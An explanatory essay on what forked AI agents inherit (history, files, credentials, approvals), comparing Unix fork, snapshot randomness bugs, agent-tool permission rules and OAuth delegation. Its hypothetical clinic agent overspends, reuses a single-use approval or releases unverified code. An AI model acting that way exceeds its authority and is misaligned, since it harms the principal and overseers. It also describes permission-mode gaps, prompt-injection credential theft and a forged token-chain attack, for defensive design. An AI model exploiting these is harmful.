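# What forked AI agents inherit: promises, memories, credentials and responsibility

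## What happens when an AI agent is forked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, with a task, tools, and a record of what it has done so far. Forking an agent means starting a second agent from a copy of the first one's history, after which both continue separately. Programmers do this routinely, since the history is a file and easy to copy. Both records contain the original's purchases, permissions and promises, though only one agent made them. Whoever forks the agent has to decide which of the two may spend the remaining money and which must reply to the people still waiting for answers.

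### What an agent consists of while it runs

The model is the part of an AI agent that matters least when the agent is forked. It is a trained network that turns text into more text, and any number of agents can use the same one at once. Agents that share a model differ mostly in the text they each send to it.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's message. A program assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the message. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The program runs any tool the model requests, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a final message. When the user writes again,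 the program sends the entire history with the new message at the end. OpenAI's server doesn't need to keep earlier prompts, because each new one contains everything the model needs.

The text that a model has before it when it acts is its context. Because the context carries the instructions, the conversation and the tool results, anyone who copies it has copied most of what the agent knows about its own situation. (Not all of it is readable: Codex passes the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form.)

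A context has a maximum length, and long jobs outgrow it. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service hosted by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that keeps a fuller record outside the context. The service splits an agent into a session log that the system only adds to; a "harness", the program that runs the loop; and a sandbox, a closed-off environment where the model can run code and edit files. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The context at any moment is a selection from that log, perhaps with the older parts summarized. An agent may also have stored memory, meaning notes that it saves to files and reads in later sessions. Its workspace is the set of files and running programs that it works on.

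A credential is data, such as a signed token or key, that proves to a service what its holder may do. Anthropic at first ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker who slipped instructions into something Claude read could get them just by persuading Claude to look at its own environment. The company then moved the tokens where code in the container couldn't reach them, many of them into a vault. When Claude calls an outside tool, a proxy fetches the credential from the vault and makes the call, so the harness never receives it.

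### What a fork duplicates

A fork always duplicates the conversation history. What happens to the agent's files, memory and credentials depends on the system and on where each is stored. According to Anthropic's *Work with sessions*, a forked agent in the company's toolkit for programmers gets its own session identifier and a copy of the conversation, including every tool call and result, while the original keeps its identifier and history. The toolkit does not copy files, so if one agent edits a document, the other agent, working in the same directory, sees the change. The same is true of memory stored in ordinary files. If a vault serves both sessions, both agents can use a key in it without anyone copying the key. A key that someone pasted into the conversation is copied with the rest of the conversation.

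Programmers can duplicate the workspace as well. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built a file system in which each branch has its own view of the files and copies a file only when it first changes it. Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds. Programmers cannot duplicate the supplier, bank or mailbox at the other end of a tool call, so all the branches deal with the same ones.

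Two agents exist after a fork, and "copy" below means either of them. Copy A keeps the old identifier and copy B gets a new one. The identifier may be the only difference between them at the moment of the fork.

### Forks, subagents and checkpoints

People usually fork an agent to try something without giving up what they already have. Wang and Zheng give the example of a software agent that tries several candidate fixes for a bug at once and keeps the one that passes the tests. In their design, the original pauses while the branches work, the first branch to succeed writes its changes back, and the system invalidates the rest. Because only one branch survives, very little can go wrong with promises or budgets, provided the branches touch nothing outside their own workspaces. It is harder when both copies keep running and deal with the outside world.

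A subagent is an agent that another agent starts for part of its task, usually from a short brief. According to Anthropic's guide to subagents, an ordinary subagent sees none of the main conversation and works from a message that the main agent writes for it. Its long test output or search results stay out of the main agent's context. Some products also offer forked subagents, which inherit the whole conversation, do a side job and return only the final result. Anthropic recommends a fork when any other subagent would need too much background to be useful. For such tasks, a fork can also be cheaper than a fresh subagent, because the model's servers can reuse the computation already done on the shared history.

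In *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness*, Bengre and Curme (2026) offer a sensible rule for deciding whether a new agent should get the main agent's history. A worker repairing a fault that the main agent has already diagnosed should get the history, or it will have to rediscover the evidence. A reviewer should start without it, because the main agent's reasoning would anchor its judgement. Bengre and Curme are concerned with quality and cost, but the choice also determines what the new agent knows about its obligations. A fork has read every condition still in the original's context, while a subagent has read only those included in its brief.

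A checkpoint is a saved state of an agent, and restoring it means starting the agent again from that state. People do this to recover from a crash or a mistake, and also to explore alternatives. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes agents in chip design and other fields that keep a long session open with a tool, make a change, look at the result, and then continue, go back or clone the session to try alternatives in parallel. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems and found roughly three kinds of checkpoint. Some save the conversation and the progress of the task, some save the project files, and some save a whole virtual machine with its running programs. The coding agent Cline lets its user restore the files and keep the conversation, or the reverse.

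Such partial restores can leave an agent in a state that never existed before. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if file edits are undone while a program keeps running, the program and the files no longer match. Wu and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent removes malware from a code repository, scans it and records a clean result. A restore then brings back the infected files but keeps the scan record, and the agent may release the infected version as verified. Even a complete restore of the system doesn't undo what has happened outside it, so an agent restored to a point before a payment may reuse a one-time approval and pay again.

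Restoring a snapshot normally leaves one agent, at an earlier point in its history, while forking leaves two. But some systems can start several new sandboxes from one snapshot, and restoring a snapshot while the original agent is still running is a fork.

Finally, merging two copies combines their states into one agent or one shared memory. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, describe how these operations can interact when an agent buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets approval for one purchase, chooses supplier R and authorises payment. It then restores the checkpoint to see what supplier L would have offered, and merges that branch back into the current one. A system that checks only the restored workspace may ask for approval again, or go ahead with L even though payment to R is already authorised.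 Zheng, Song and colleagues propose that the surrounding system judge each such step from a record that the agent cannot alter.

### The philosophers' version

Philosophers discussed a similar case, called fission, long before anyone could fork an AI agent. Many of them hold that a person persists through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character in which later mental states depend on earlier ones. Suppose surgeons transplant each hemisphere of someone's cerebrum into a different empty head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls the two recipients Lefty and Righty. Each is psychologically continuous with the original person. Parfit (1971), who credits the operation to David Wiggins, adds in *Personal Identity* that both have the original's character and apparent memories of his life. Yet Lefty and Righty are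 two people, and one thing cannot be identical with two. Forking differs from fission in some ways, because it copies the whole history instead of dividing a brain, and the computer gives one of the copies the old identifier.

### The clinic's purchasing agent

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to buy its supplies. The clinic is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The clinic gave the agent a budget of $10,000, of which $6,000 is left. It also gave the agent a single-use approval, which permits one order of up to $3,000 and expires when the agent places that order. The agent has promised supplier S an answer by Friday at 5 pm. A rival of S has sent the agent a quote in confidence. Yesterday, the agent mistakenly ordered 40 boxes of gloves at $10 each when the clinic wanted 4, spending $400 instead of $40.

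At noon the clinic forks the agent, perhaps so that one copy can handle routine orders while the other compares suppliers. Copies A and B now have identical contexts, which list $6,000, an unused approval, a promise to S, a confidential quote and too many gloves. Copying the text that describes these holdings affects each kind differently.

| Kind of holding | At the clinic | After the fork |
|---|---|---|
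| Facts, which anyone can copy freely | Prices, stock levels, what S sells | Both copies have them |
| Things that must not multiply | The $6,000; the approval for one order | The copies together have what the agent had |
| Restrictions, which bind every holder | Confidentiality of the rival's quote | Each copy is bound in full |
| The past | The order for 40 boxes | It happened once; both copies have the record |

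Facts cause the least trouble, and giving them to both agents is the point of forking, but they do become outdated. "There is $6,000 left" is true in both contexts at noon and becomes false in B's as soon as A buys something.

If each copy relies on its own context, each may spend the remaining $6,000. With the $4,000 already spent, the clinic ends up paying $16,000 from a $10,000 budget. An accounting system that checks every order against one shared balance prevents this, but it doesn't stop the copies from using the same approval twice. Suppose that A uses the approval for a $3,000 order, and that B, whose context still lists it as unused, places another $3,000 order. The remaining $6,000 covers both orders, but nobody approved the second. Somebody therefore has to track whether the approval has been used, separately from the money.

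A restriction, by contrast, binds both copies. Both have read the rival's quote, so both must keep it from S, and neither copy's duty reduces the other's duty. The quote contains both a fact, which is the price, and a restriction, which is the condition attached to it. A fork copies the two together. If copy A later starts a subagent and mentions only the price in its brief, the subagent won't know about the condition.

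The agent placed the glove order before the fork, so forking can't undo or repeat it. B's context describes the order in the same words as A's, as though B had placed it, but the supplier's records may show only the identifier that A still has. The 36 surplus boxes have not yet been returned, so two diligent copies could each arrange the return.

The promise to S does not fit neatly into the table. Like the approval, it should be acted on only once. S expects one answer, and two would be a problem, especially if A accepts and B declines. But an unused approval does no harm, while failing to answer S by 5 pm on Friday breaks the promise. That could happen because each copy knows about the promise and might reasonably assume the other is handling it.

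### The questions that follow

Before either copy places another order, the clinic has to decide whether B gets the old agent's credentials, weaker ones or none, and who keeps track of the $6,000. It also has to decide which copy writes to S, what happens if that copy stops running on Friday morning, and whether a subagent should be told about the confidential quote. If the clinic merges the copies next week, it will have to decide how to handle conflicting memories, or a purchase that each copy remembers making.

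Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that when an AI causes harm, the law must first identify which AI did it. They divide this problem into two tasks. The first is to connect an action to the human or organisation behind it, which is easy at the clinic because both copies work for the same principal. The second is to tell the agents themselves apart, as lasting units that a penalty or restriction could usefully reach. This is harder for the clinic. If it wants to lower the spending limit of the agent that ordered 40 boxes of gloves, should it lower A's, B's or both? Does the answer depend on which copy, if either, is yesterday's agent, or may the clinic simply make a rule?

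## What Unix processes inherit, and the bugs that followed

Programmers have been copying running programs for more than fifty years and have learned what goes wrong. A process is a running program together with its memory and open files. On Unix-like systems such as Linux, a process can start another by calling fork, which makes a copy of the process. Most of what the copy inherits is harmless or useful, but bugs arise when it inherits unfinished work or things that only one process should have.

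### How the call works

The Open Group's *fork* defines the fork call for POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow. When a program calls fork, which takes no arguments, the kernel (the core of the operating system) creates a child process that is an exact copy of the original, or parent, apart from a list of exceptions. Both processes continue from the same point in the program. The call returns 0 in the child and the child's process number in the parent, so a programmer can test the result and make the two processes do different things. If the system has no room for another process, the call returns -1 and creates no child.

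Programmers fork a process either to have two processes run the same program, as when a web server handles many visitors, or to start a different program. In the second case, the child soon calls exec, which replaces the copied program with the new one. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, does this for most commands.

| At the fork, the child | What this applies to |
|---|---|
| gets its own copy | Memory, including unsent output and the state of any locks kept there |
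| shares with the parent | Open files and the current position in each; memory that the programmer marked as shared |
| gets a new one | Process number; count of processor time used, which starts at zero |
| goes without | Record locks on files; pending signals; timers; unfinished background reads and writes; all threads except the one that called fork |

The parent and child share a position in the file, so if the parent has read the first 100 bytes and the child reads the next 10, the parent's next read starts at byte 111. A record lock stays with the parent because it gives one process exclusive use of part of a file, and two holders would defeat its purpose. The clinic's single-use approval could stay with copy A for the same reason.

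Signals are short notices to a process, such as a request to stop. A signal that arrives before the fork is only for the parent, but one sent afterwards to the whole group of processes should reach both parent and child. Timers also stay with the parent. If agents followed the same rule, a reminder to answer supplier S by Friday at 5 pm would go off only for copy A, or not at all if A had stopped by then.

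### Output written twice

Each write to a file requires a call to the kernel, so programs collect small pieces of text in a buffer in their own memory and send them together. If a program forks while a log line is still in the buffer, the child gets a copy of the buffer along with the rest of the program's memory. Each process writes out its buffer when it exits, so the line appears in the log twice. Programs can prevent this by writing out the buffer just before forking.

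*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) treats this as an example of a wider fault. The kernel can apply the right rule to open files because it manages them, but it can't detect unsent output in a program's memory, so programmers have to deal with that themselves. If the clinic's agent had drafted an order by noon but not sent it, both copies would have the draft.

### A lock that nobody can release

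A process may run several threads, which are separate sequences of instructions that share its memory. Before a thread changes shared data, it takes a lock, and any other thread that needs the data waits until the first one releases it. Suppose thread 1 is reserving memory, and so holds the memory allocator's lock, when thread 2 calls fork. The child gets a copy of the memory, in which the lock is marked as taken, but the only thread it gets is a copy of thread 2. Thread 1 isn't there to release the lock, so the child waits forever the first time it tries to reserve memory.

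Forcing the lock open isn't safe, because thread 1 may have been halfway through changing the data, as Python developers point out in the online discussion *Switching default multiprocessing context to "spawn" on POSIX as well*. One of them posted a short program in which one thread prints "hello" 1,000 times while the main thread starts a child that does nothing. On Linux it froze "pretty reliably". Programmers can run into this problem without knowing that their program has threads, because widely used libraries such as NumPy start them in the background.

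The Open Group considered and rejected a call named forkall that would copy every thread. If a thread was reading from a file at the time of the fork, two threads would be reading from it afterwards, and a copied thread might make a system call that only the parent should make. Copying every thread risks doing work twice, while copying only one risks leaving work unfinished, and the clinic has much the same choice with its reply to S.

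As a partial fix, each library can register functions that typically take its locks before the fork and release them in both processes afterwards. This works only if every library does it, and many don't. POSIX also restricts the child of a multithreaded program to a short list of functions until it calls exec, and the list excludes memory allocation.

Python no longer forks busy processes by default. Python's *multiprocessing*, the manual for its tools for running several processes, describes three ways to start one. "Fork" copies the parent as it stands. "Spawn" starts a fresh process and gives it only what its task requires, which is rather slow. "Forkserver" starts a helper process, normally with a single thread, and forks the helper for each new worker. Forkserver became the default on Unix systems other than macOS in version 3.14, released on 7 October 2025, according to Python's release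 notes (2025). macOS and Windows already used spawn.

The change breaks some programs. Python must now convert whatever it passes to a worker into bytes and back, which it cannot do with every kind of object. Other programs depend on workers inheriting from the parent process. One library relies on sharing open files, so Logan (2025), in *Prefer multiprocessing 'fork' start method if available*, patched it to request fork explicitly.

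### The same random numbers twice

A random number generator keeps some secret data, its state, in memory. It computes each number from the state and then changes the state. A fork copies the state, so parent and child produce the same "random" numbers unless one of them adds new random data to its copy. Programs use such numbers to make encryption keys, so anyone who learned one process's key would have the other's too.

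The fix is to make the states differ before either process draws another number. Linux lets a programmer mark a stretch of memory for the kernel to wipe in the child, and a generator whose state has been wiped can start again from a fresh seed. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) describes another approach, used by the web server Apache. Apache sets up one generator when it starts and then forks children to handle requests. Before handling a request, each child mixes in the time, its process number and some of the contents of its memory. No two running children have the same process number, so their random numbers differ.

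This fails when someone copies the whole machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and a snapshot can save all of it, including its memory. If an operator starts the machine twice from one snapshot, Apache's children have the same process numbers and memory both times, and the clock may also show the same time.

Ristenpart and Yilek tested whether this happens in practice. They opened a browser in a virtual machine, took a snapshot and visited a secure website, then restored the snapshot and visited a different site. In all three trials, Firefox sent both sites the same secret value, from which browser and site derive their encryption keys. Either site could therefore have worked out the keys for the user's session with the other. Moving the mouse prevented this, because Firefox added fresh randomness after every 100 mouse events. Security experts had been recommending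 that people browse inside a virtual machine and restore a snapshot to remove malware.

The result for servers was worse. Some servers prove who they are with DSA, a method of signing messages that needs a new random number k for each signature. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on k and public values, and the second is s = (h + x·r)/k, where h is a digest of the message, x is the server's private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a public prime. If the server signs two different messages with the same k, both signatures have the same r, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

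k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then x = (s₁·k − h₁)/r.

An attacker can see everything on the right-hand side of the first equation, and can then use the second to get the private key and impersonate the server. Ristenpart and Yilek restarted an Apache server from one snapshot five times in each of several configurations and compared all ten pairs of runs. With the virtualization program VirtualBox, all ten pairs revealed the key, even though the machine was set to correct its clock, because it answered requests before making the correction. With VMware, the number of pairs that revealed the key ranged from zero to six.

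Fetching fresh randomness from the operating system isn't enough, because the snapshot also contains the operating system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux's generator produced the same bits each time the machine resumed from a snapshot. Ristenpart and Yilek proposed limiting the damage with a method they call hedging, in which the program computes k from the random value, the message and the key. Different messages then get different values of k even when the random value repeats.

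A later fix lets a virtual machine detect that it is a copy. Under a Microsoft specification, the software running the machine gives it a 16-byte identifier and changes the identifier whenever someone clones or rewinds the machine. Donenfeld (2022), in *propagating vmgenid outward and upward*, describes the Linux driver he had just finished, which reseeds the kernel's random number generator when notified of a change. The notification can arrive after the copy has started running, which leaves a short gap before the generator is reseeded. Donenfeld would have preferred a counter that the generator could check before each use.

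Reseeding the kernel doesn't help programs that made their keys before the copy. Donenfeld also maintains WireGuard, which encrypts network traffic, and notes that it has to discard its existing sessions after a machine forks. The kernel fix has spread slowly. A problem report from NetBSD (2024), another Unix-like system, contains a new driver of the same kind.

### Whether fork was a mistake

Baumann and colleagues want operating systems to retire fork. They say it began as a shortcut, 27 lines of assembly code that copied the parent because that was easiest on the computer of the time. By 2019, POSIX listed 25 special cases in what the child receives. They also object on security grounds that a child inherits everything its programmer doesn't remember to remove, including open files and any passwords in memory. This violates the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only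 the access it needs.

They also object that fork is slow. Modern kernels don't copy a page of memory until one of the processes changes it, but preparing for this still delayed Google's Chrome browser by up to 100 milliseconds. An alternative call, posix_spawn, started a new program in about half a millisecond, however large the parent process was.

Delaying the copying also creates a problem much like the clinic's $6,000. After a fork, each process may write to all of its memory, and the machine may not have room for both. A kernel can refuse the fork unless it has enough memory for that case. By default, Linux allows the fork and kills a process if memory runs out. In *Microsoft research*, ecree (2019), a reader of the technology site LWN, replied that a kernel could reserve the memory at the fork and release it when the child calls exec.

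The case for fork is largely its simplicity. It takes no arguments, while the equivalent Windows call takes ten. Between fork and exec, the child can use ordinary calls to redirect its output or give up permissions, so fork's designers didn't have to foresee every setting. Baumann and colleagues concede that posix_spawn still lacks some of these settings. Some programs also need the copy itself. The database Redis forks so that the child can save a consistent copy of the data while the parent keeps working. LWN's *Microsoft Research* (2019) found Baumann and colleagues' discussion of better alternatives limited.

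In *Fork considered harmful*, a thread on a mailing list about Unix history, Cross (2019) disliked the paper's tone but agreed with most of its substance. Losh (2019) quotes Noel Chiappa in the same thread. Chiappa thought both sides had good points, and saw a familiar pattern in which a growing system has to split a mechanism that did two jobs. Agent toolkits have already made this split. Starting a subagent from a brief is close to spawn, and the advice of Baumann and colleagues applies to it fairly directly. But the clinic needs a copy, because it forked its agent so that B would know what A knows.

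### What carries over to agents

The most useful practice to borrow from POSIX is specifying inheritance item by item. The clinic can do the same, as the designers of some agent runtimes modelled on processes have done. B can have its own copy of the price list and a new identifier, share one account balance with A, and not inherit the approval.

Unix also lets a programmer mark an open file "close-on-exec", so that the kernel closes it when the child starts a different program. The child can still use the file until then, but the 2024 edition of POSIX includes a stronger flag that keeps a file from passing to the child at all. With either flag, the child still inherits any file the programmer forgets to mark. The clinic would do better with the opposite default for credentials, where B receives only the ones somebody has listed.

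Secrets need renewal as well. If the agent logged in to a supplier's website before noon, B should log in again to get its own session, for the same reason that WireGuard discards its sessions.

The comparison has an important limit, because a Unix process doesn't reinterpret what it inherits. The mark that shows a lock as taken has the same effect in the child as in the parent, and a child cannot read from a file that the kernel has closed. A language model gets its history as text, and what it does depends on how it reads that text. From the line "I will answer S by Friday", B might conclude that it should write to S or that A will, and a note from the clinic saying that B is the copy might change its conclusion. Telling B to ignore the approval is therefore much weaker than closing a file, because it works only if B complies. An ordering system that rejects B's use of the approval works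 regardless. But B can also read that it is a copy and ask the clinic which of the old agent's duties it now has. A Unix process can do this only if a programmer has written the code for it.

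## Choosing what a forked agent copies, shares and drops

Some tools that fork agents give the copy nearly every permission the original had. Agent libOS, a research system, instead rechecks each permission before giving it to the copy.

### What current tools do

Anthropic's Agent SDK lets programmers fork a saved session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of fork. The /fork command copies the user's session into a second one that runs in the background. The other kind is the forked subagent, which Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* compares with an ordinary subagent.

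Other developers offer a similar choice. In LangChain's *ForkedSubAgent*, part of the reference manual for the Deep Agents library, a subagent is "isolated" unless the programmer selects "fork". OpenClaw, an agent that people use through chat apps such as Telegram, has options with the same names. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting code editors to agents, has a draft fork request that was still behind an "unstable" flag in mid-November 2026.

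| Tool | Conversation | Tools and permissions | Files | Stored memory | Can the copy fork again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent SDK, session fork | Full copy | Programmer lists allowed tools on each call | Shared | Shared if kept in files | Yes |
| Claude Code, /fork | Full copy | Same permission mode and "don't ask again" answers | Usually a separate checkout before code changes | As in any session | Yes |
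| Claude Code, forked subagent | Full copy | Same tools as the main agent | Shared unless Claude requests a separate checkout | Only what the conversation contains | No |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagent | Brief only | Own tool list; own mode in some cases | Shared unless set otherwise | Own notes, if switched on | Yes, within three layers of subagents |
| LangChain, fork | Full copy | Own file permissions replace the parent's | Parent's file permissions by default | Parent's memory and skills | No setting for this |
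| LangChain, isolated | Task only | As above | As above | Not inherited | No setting for this |
| OpenClaw | Task only by default; full copy on request | Parent's tools minus messaging and scheduling | Caller can choose the folder | Memory file not loaded | Not by default |
| Agent Client Protocol (draft) | Full copy, or up to a chosen point | Request lists the tool servers | Request names the folder | No rule | Yes, if the agent supports it |

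Claude Code's defaults changed during 2026, so older instructions may be wrong. According to mythos.one, the main change came in August, when version 2.1.232 began letting Claude start forked subagents on its own in interactive sessions. Version 2.1.302 made this the default everywhere, though a user can forbid it with one line in the settings. The /fork command, which used to start a forked subagent, now copies the whole session unless the user has turned off the screen that lists background sessions. A forked subagent ends when its task is done, but a copied session stays available for more work, and the user has to remember that it exists.

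Claude Code blocks forks of some sessions. For example, if the user started a session with a restricted list of tools, the copy wouldn't inherit the restriction, so Anthropic chose to block the fork rather than make a partial copy. That seems right, since the copy might otherwise have tools that the user had withheld from the original.

The Agent Client Protocol's draft requires whoever requests a fork to supply the tools again. The stated reason is that Claude doesn't keep a record of which tool servers a session used. The Agent SDK also leaves the list of allowed tools to the programmer. One of Anthropic's examples starts a session that may only read and search files, then resumes it with editing and writing allowed. Under either design, a copy may lack tools that its history describes, or have tools that the original never had.

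The draft also allows a fork from an earlier point in the conversation, which copies nothing after that point. The clinic could fork its agent from just before the rival's quote arrived, so B wouldn't have the quote and couldn't reveal it to supplier S. This is more reliable than telling B to ignore the quote, but B would also miss every price and promise that came later.

The right to fork again matters because each generation can double the number of agents. If A and B each forked once more, four contexts would list the same unused approval.

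### When a subagent's own setting doesn't count

Claude Code's permission mode determines which actions need the user's approval. A programmer can give an ordinary subagent its own mode, but the main conversation's mode often overrides it.

| Main conversation's mode | Mode the subagent runs in |
|---|---|
| Accept edits, auto (a classifier reviews actions) or bypass (no prompts) | The main conversation's mode |
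| Plan (read-only) | Plan, with an exception for some agent teams |
| Manual (asks the user) or don't ask (refuses instead of asking) | The subagent's own setting, but never bypass |

Suppose a programmer sets up a code-review subagent in plan mode so that it can only read. If the user has switched the main conversation to accept edits, the subagent runs in that mode too, and Claude Code approves its edits automatically. If the main conversation is in manual mode, a subagent set to accept edits can change files without asking, even though the agent that started it has to ask.

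The mode is therefore a poor way to restrict a subagent. Removing tools works better, because no mode gives a subagent a tool its programmer has removed. But a subagent without the editing tool can still change files if it can run shell commands.

Permissions can also spread from a subagent to the agent that started it. When a background subagent in Claude Code asks for permission, the user may choose an answer that lasts for the rest of the session. Claude Code then applies that answer to the main conversation too.

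If a programmer gives a LangChain subagent its own file permissions, they replace those it would inherit from its parent. The manual's example is a subagent that can read a folder closed to its parent. This could be useful for keeping sensitive files with one small agent, but it breaks the rule of attenuation, under which a derived permission can't allow more than the original. The parent could also learn what the files contain by asking the subagent.

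OpenClaw removes the messaging tool from every subagent, so at the clinic only the main agent could write to S. But subagents can always fall back on the main agent's logins, and OpenClaw doesn't yet support fully separate logins for them.

### Approval from another agent

In Claude Code, a message from one agent to another never counts as the user's approval and can't change the recipient's permission settings. A subagent's report reaches the main agent under a header stating that any approval claimed in the report carries no authority from the user. Anthropic also has software scan the reports and flag any that mention certain permission settings. OpenClaw likewise treats a subagent's output as evidence for the main agent to check. If the clinic followed this rule, A couldn't authorise a second order by telling B that the clinic had agreed to it.

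The rule doesn't help with approvals in the copied conversation. B would find the clinic's own message permitting one order of up to $3,000, and nothing in it shows that the clinic was addressing only one of two agents. Copying "don't ask again" answers has a similar effect, since the user gave each answer to one agent and it now covers two. That does little harm when the permission is to look up stock levels, but the user should probably have to renew a permission to spend money.

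### How Agent libOS forks an agent

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime, the program around the model that carries out its requests. In this runtime, changing which requests an agent can make never changes its permissions. The runtime stores permissions outside the model's context, in records called capabilities. Each capability specifies a resource and what the holder may do with it, and may include an expiry time or a limit on the number of uses.

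Before each action, the runtime checks that the agent is still active, holds a suitable capability, is within its task's limits, and has any human approval it needs and enough budget. The action must pass every check, so human approval can't make up for a missing capability.

A fork in Agent libOS starts from a checkpoint, which may be hours old. The runtime then takes these steps:

1. It gives every copied process a new identity, so its records can show which copy did what.
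2. It discards any actions that the model had requested but the runtime had not yet carried out. A purchase order waiting at the time of the checkpoint can't go out a second time from the copy.
3. It compares the saved capabilities with those the original holds now. If someone has withdrawn a permission since the checkpoint, the fork can't bring it back.
4. It removes capabilities that have expired, and all those with a limited number of uses, even if some uses remain.
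5. It writes new task limits for the copy, no wider than the original's.
6. It reserves the copy's budget against the parent's, so a fork doesn't create extra budget.

The fourth step leaves a single-use approval with the original, as Unix does with a lock on a file. This is simpler than having two copies share a count of remaining uses. But if the original stops before using the approval, the copy needs a new one.

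The second step removes the waiting action but may leave the text that led to it. If the model reads in its history that it was about to order syringes, it may well request the order again. The runtime would check that request like any other and allow it if the copy had a standing permission to order.

### How well it works

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks, in which a fixed plan rather than a model chose the actions. The tasks included forking agents, reusing checkpoints and trying to gain authority. All 33 tasks succeeded, all 119 recorded effects were authorised, and the runtime blocked nothing that it should have allowed. A deliberately simple program used for comparison ran whatever tool the plan called for, and 20 of its 29 effects were unauthorised.

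Zhang also removed some of the protections one at a time. Without the step that narrows permissions at a fork, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised and one task failed its safety check. This confirms that the step prevents failures that the other checks miss. It gives little idea of how often a real copy would misuse an inherited permission, because the number of failures depends on how many of the scripted tasks tested the step.

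In 12 more runs, a real model did jobs such as repairing files and refunding a customer, with restarts and new instructions along the way. All 12 runs were safe and completed the job. But they used a single model, and they tested recovery after a restart more than they tested two copies working at once.

The runtime is also an ordinary Python program and doesn't isolate agents as a virtual machine would. If an agent has permission to run shell commands, those commands can do things the runtime doesn't check. Hostile text in a document can still lead an agent to do something harmful that its permissions allow.

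### The clinic's agent under both designs

If the clinic's system worked like Claude Code's /fork, B would get the whole conversation, the same stored logins and every "don't ask again" answer. If someone at the clinic had once chosen "don't ask again" for the ordering tool, B could place orders without asking anyone. The fork itself would not stop B from relying on the $3,000 approval.

Under Agent libOS's rules, B would keep its standing permission to look up stock levels. The approval would stay with A, so an order from B that needed it would fail.

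The $6,000 must be handled separately because Zhang's budgets cover model calls, data and processor time but not money. The clinic's accounting system could apply the same rule by reserving $2,000 for B and leaving $4,000 for A. Neither copy could then spend the other's share, as it could with a shared balance. But B couldn't place a $2,500 order even if A didn't need its $4,000.

Agent libOS would also help with the rival's quote. It labels data by sensitivity, and the labels stay attached when one agent passes the data to another, so B couldn't get around the restriction by using a subagent. But the runtime doesn't drop a label just because the model seems not to have used the data, so once B has read the quote, a person might have to release even a routine message to S.

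Neither design settles who answers S by Friday, because permissions determine only what a copy may do.

### Checklist for the person who forks

- Decide how much history the copy needs. Start an ordinary subagent if a brief would be enough, or fork from an earlier point if the copy shouldn't see something recent.
- List the tools and logins the copy needs and withhold the rest. Don't rely on a permission mode to restrict it.
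- Review every "don't ask again" answer, and cancel those that should cover only one agent.
- Leave each single-use approval with one copy, and make the ordering system reject the other copy if it tries to use it.
- Give each copy a share of the money, or charge both to one balance that the accounting system checks.
- Cancel the new copy's unsent drafts and waiting orders, and check that its history won't lead it to repeat them.
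- Give the copy its own files, or specify which shared files it may change.
- Decide whether the copy may fork again or start subagents, and set a limit.
- Tell both copies about the fork, and assign each unfinished job to one of them. At the clinic, these are the reply to S and the return of 36 boxes of gloves.

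## Issuing credentials to copies and subagents

The quickest way to let copy B place orders is to give it the token that copy A already uses, but then the clinic's ordering service couldn't tell the copies apart. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. The service couldn't set a lower limit for B or record which copy bought what. If B began ordering the wrong things, the clinic could stop it only by cancelling the token, which would also stop A.

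B therefore needs its own token, which should allow only what B's work requires. The available methods differ mainly in who can make the token, who can check it and how quickly the clinic can cancel it.

### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is a protocol that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. An authorization server issues the application a token that grants this access. The specification *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can trade one token for another, which may have fewer permissions or expire sooner. In one of its examples, the new token lasts one minute.

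A request can include a subject token, which identifies the party on whose behalf the program is asking, and an actor token, which identifies who will act. If B's request includes both, the server can issue a token that names the clinic as the subject, B as the current actor and A as an earlier actor. If the request leaves out the actor token, B gets a token that names only the clinic, and services can't tell B from the clinic. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. For a fork, it causes the same problem as a copied token.

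A service must base its decision on the token's main contents and the current actor, and treat the record of earlier actors as information only. It wouldn't refuse B's token just because A appears in the record, even if the clinic has since barred A from ordering. The record can also be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an attack disclosed in February 2026, in which a compromised program presents a subject token from one task with an actor token from another. The server then signs a record of a handover that never happened. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for checking the record.

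An exchange doesn't tie the new token to the old one. The clinic can cancel B's token and leave A's alone, which is an improvement on sharing one token. But cancelling A's token doesn't necessarily cancel the one B got in exchange for it, because the specification leaves that to each server. The program also has to contact the server for every new token.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With a macaroon, a type of token that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed at Google, A can make B's token without contacting anyone. The service that issues a macaroon has a secret key K. It computes a code from K and the macaroon's identifier, using HMAC, a function whose result nobody can compute without the key or run backwards to find it:

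s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

To restrict the macaroon, A adds a condition, called a caveat, and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "total at most $500")

A gives B the identifier, the caveat and s₁, but not s₀. B can add further caveats in the same way but can't remove A's, because that would require s₀. The service, which knows K, recomputes the whole series and checks that every caveat holds.

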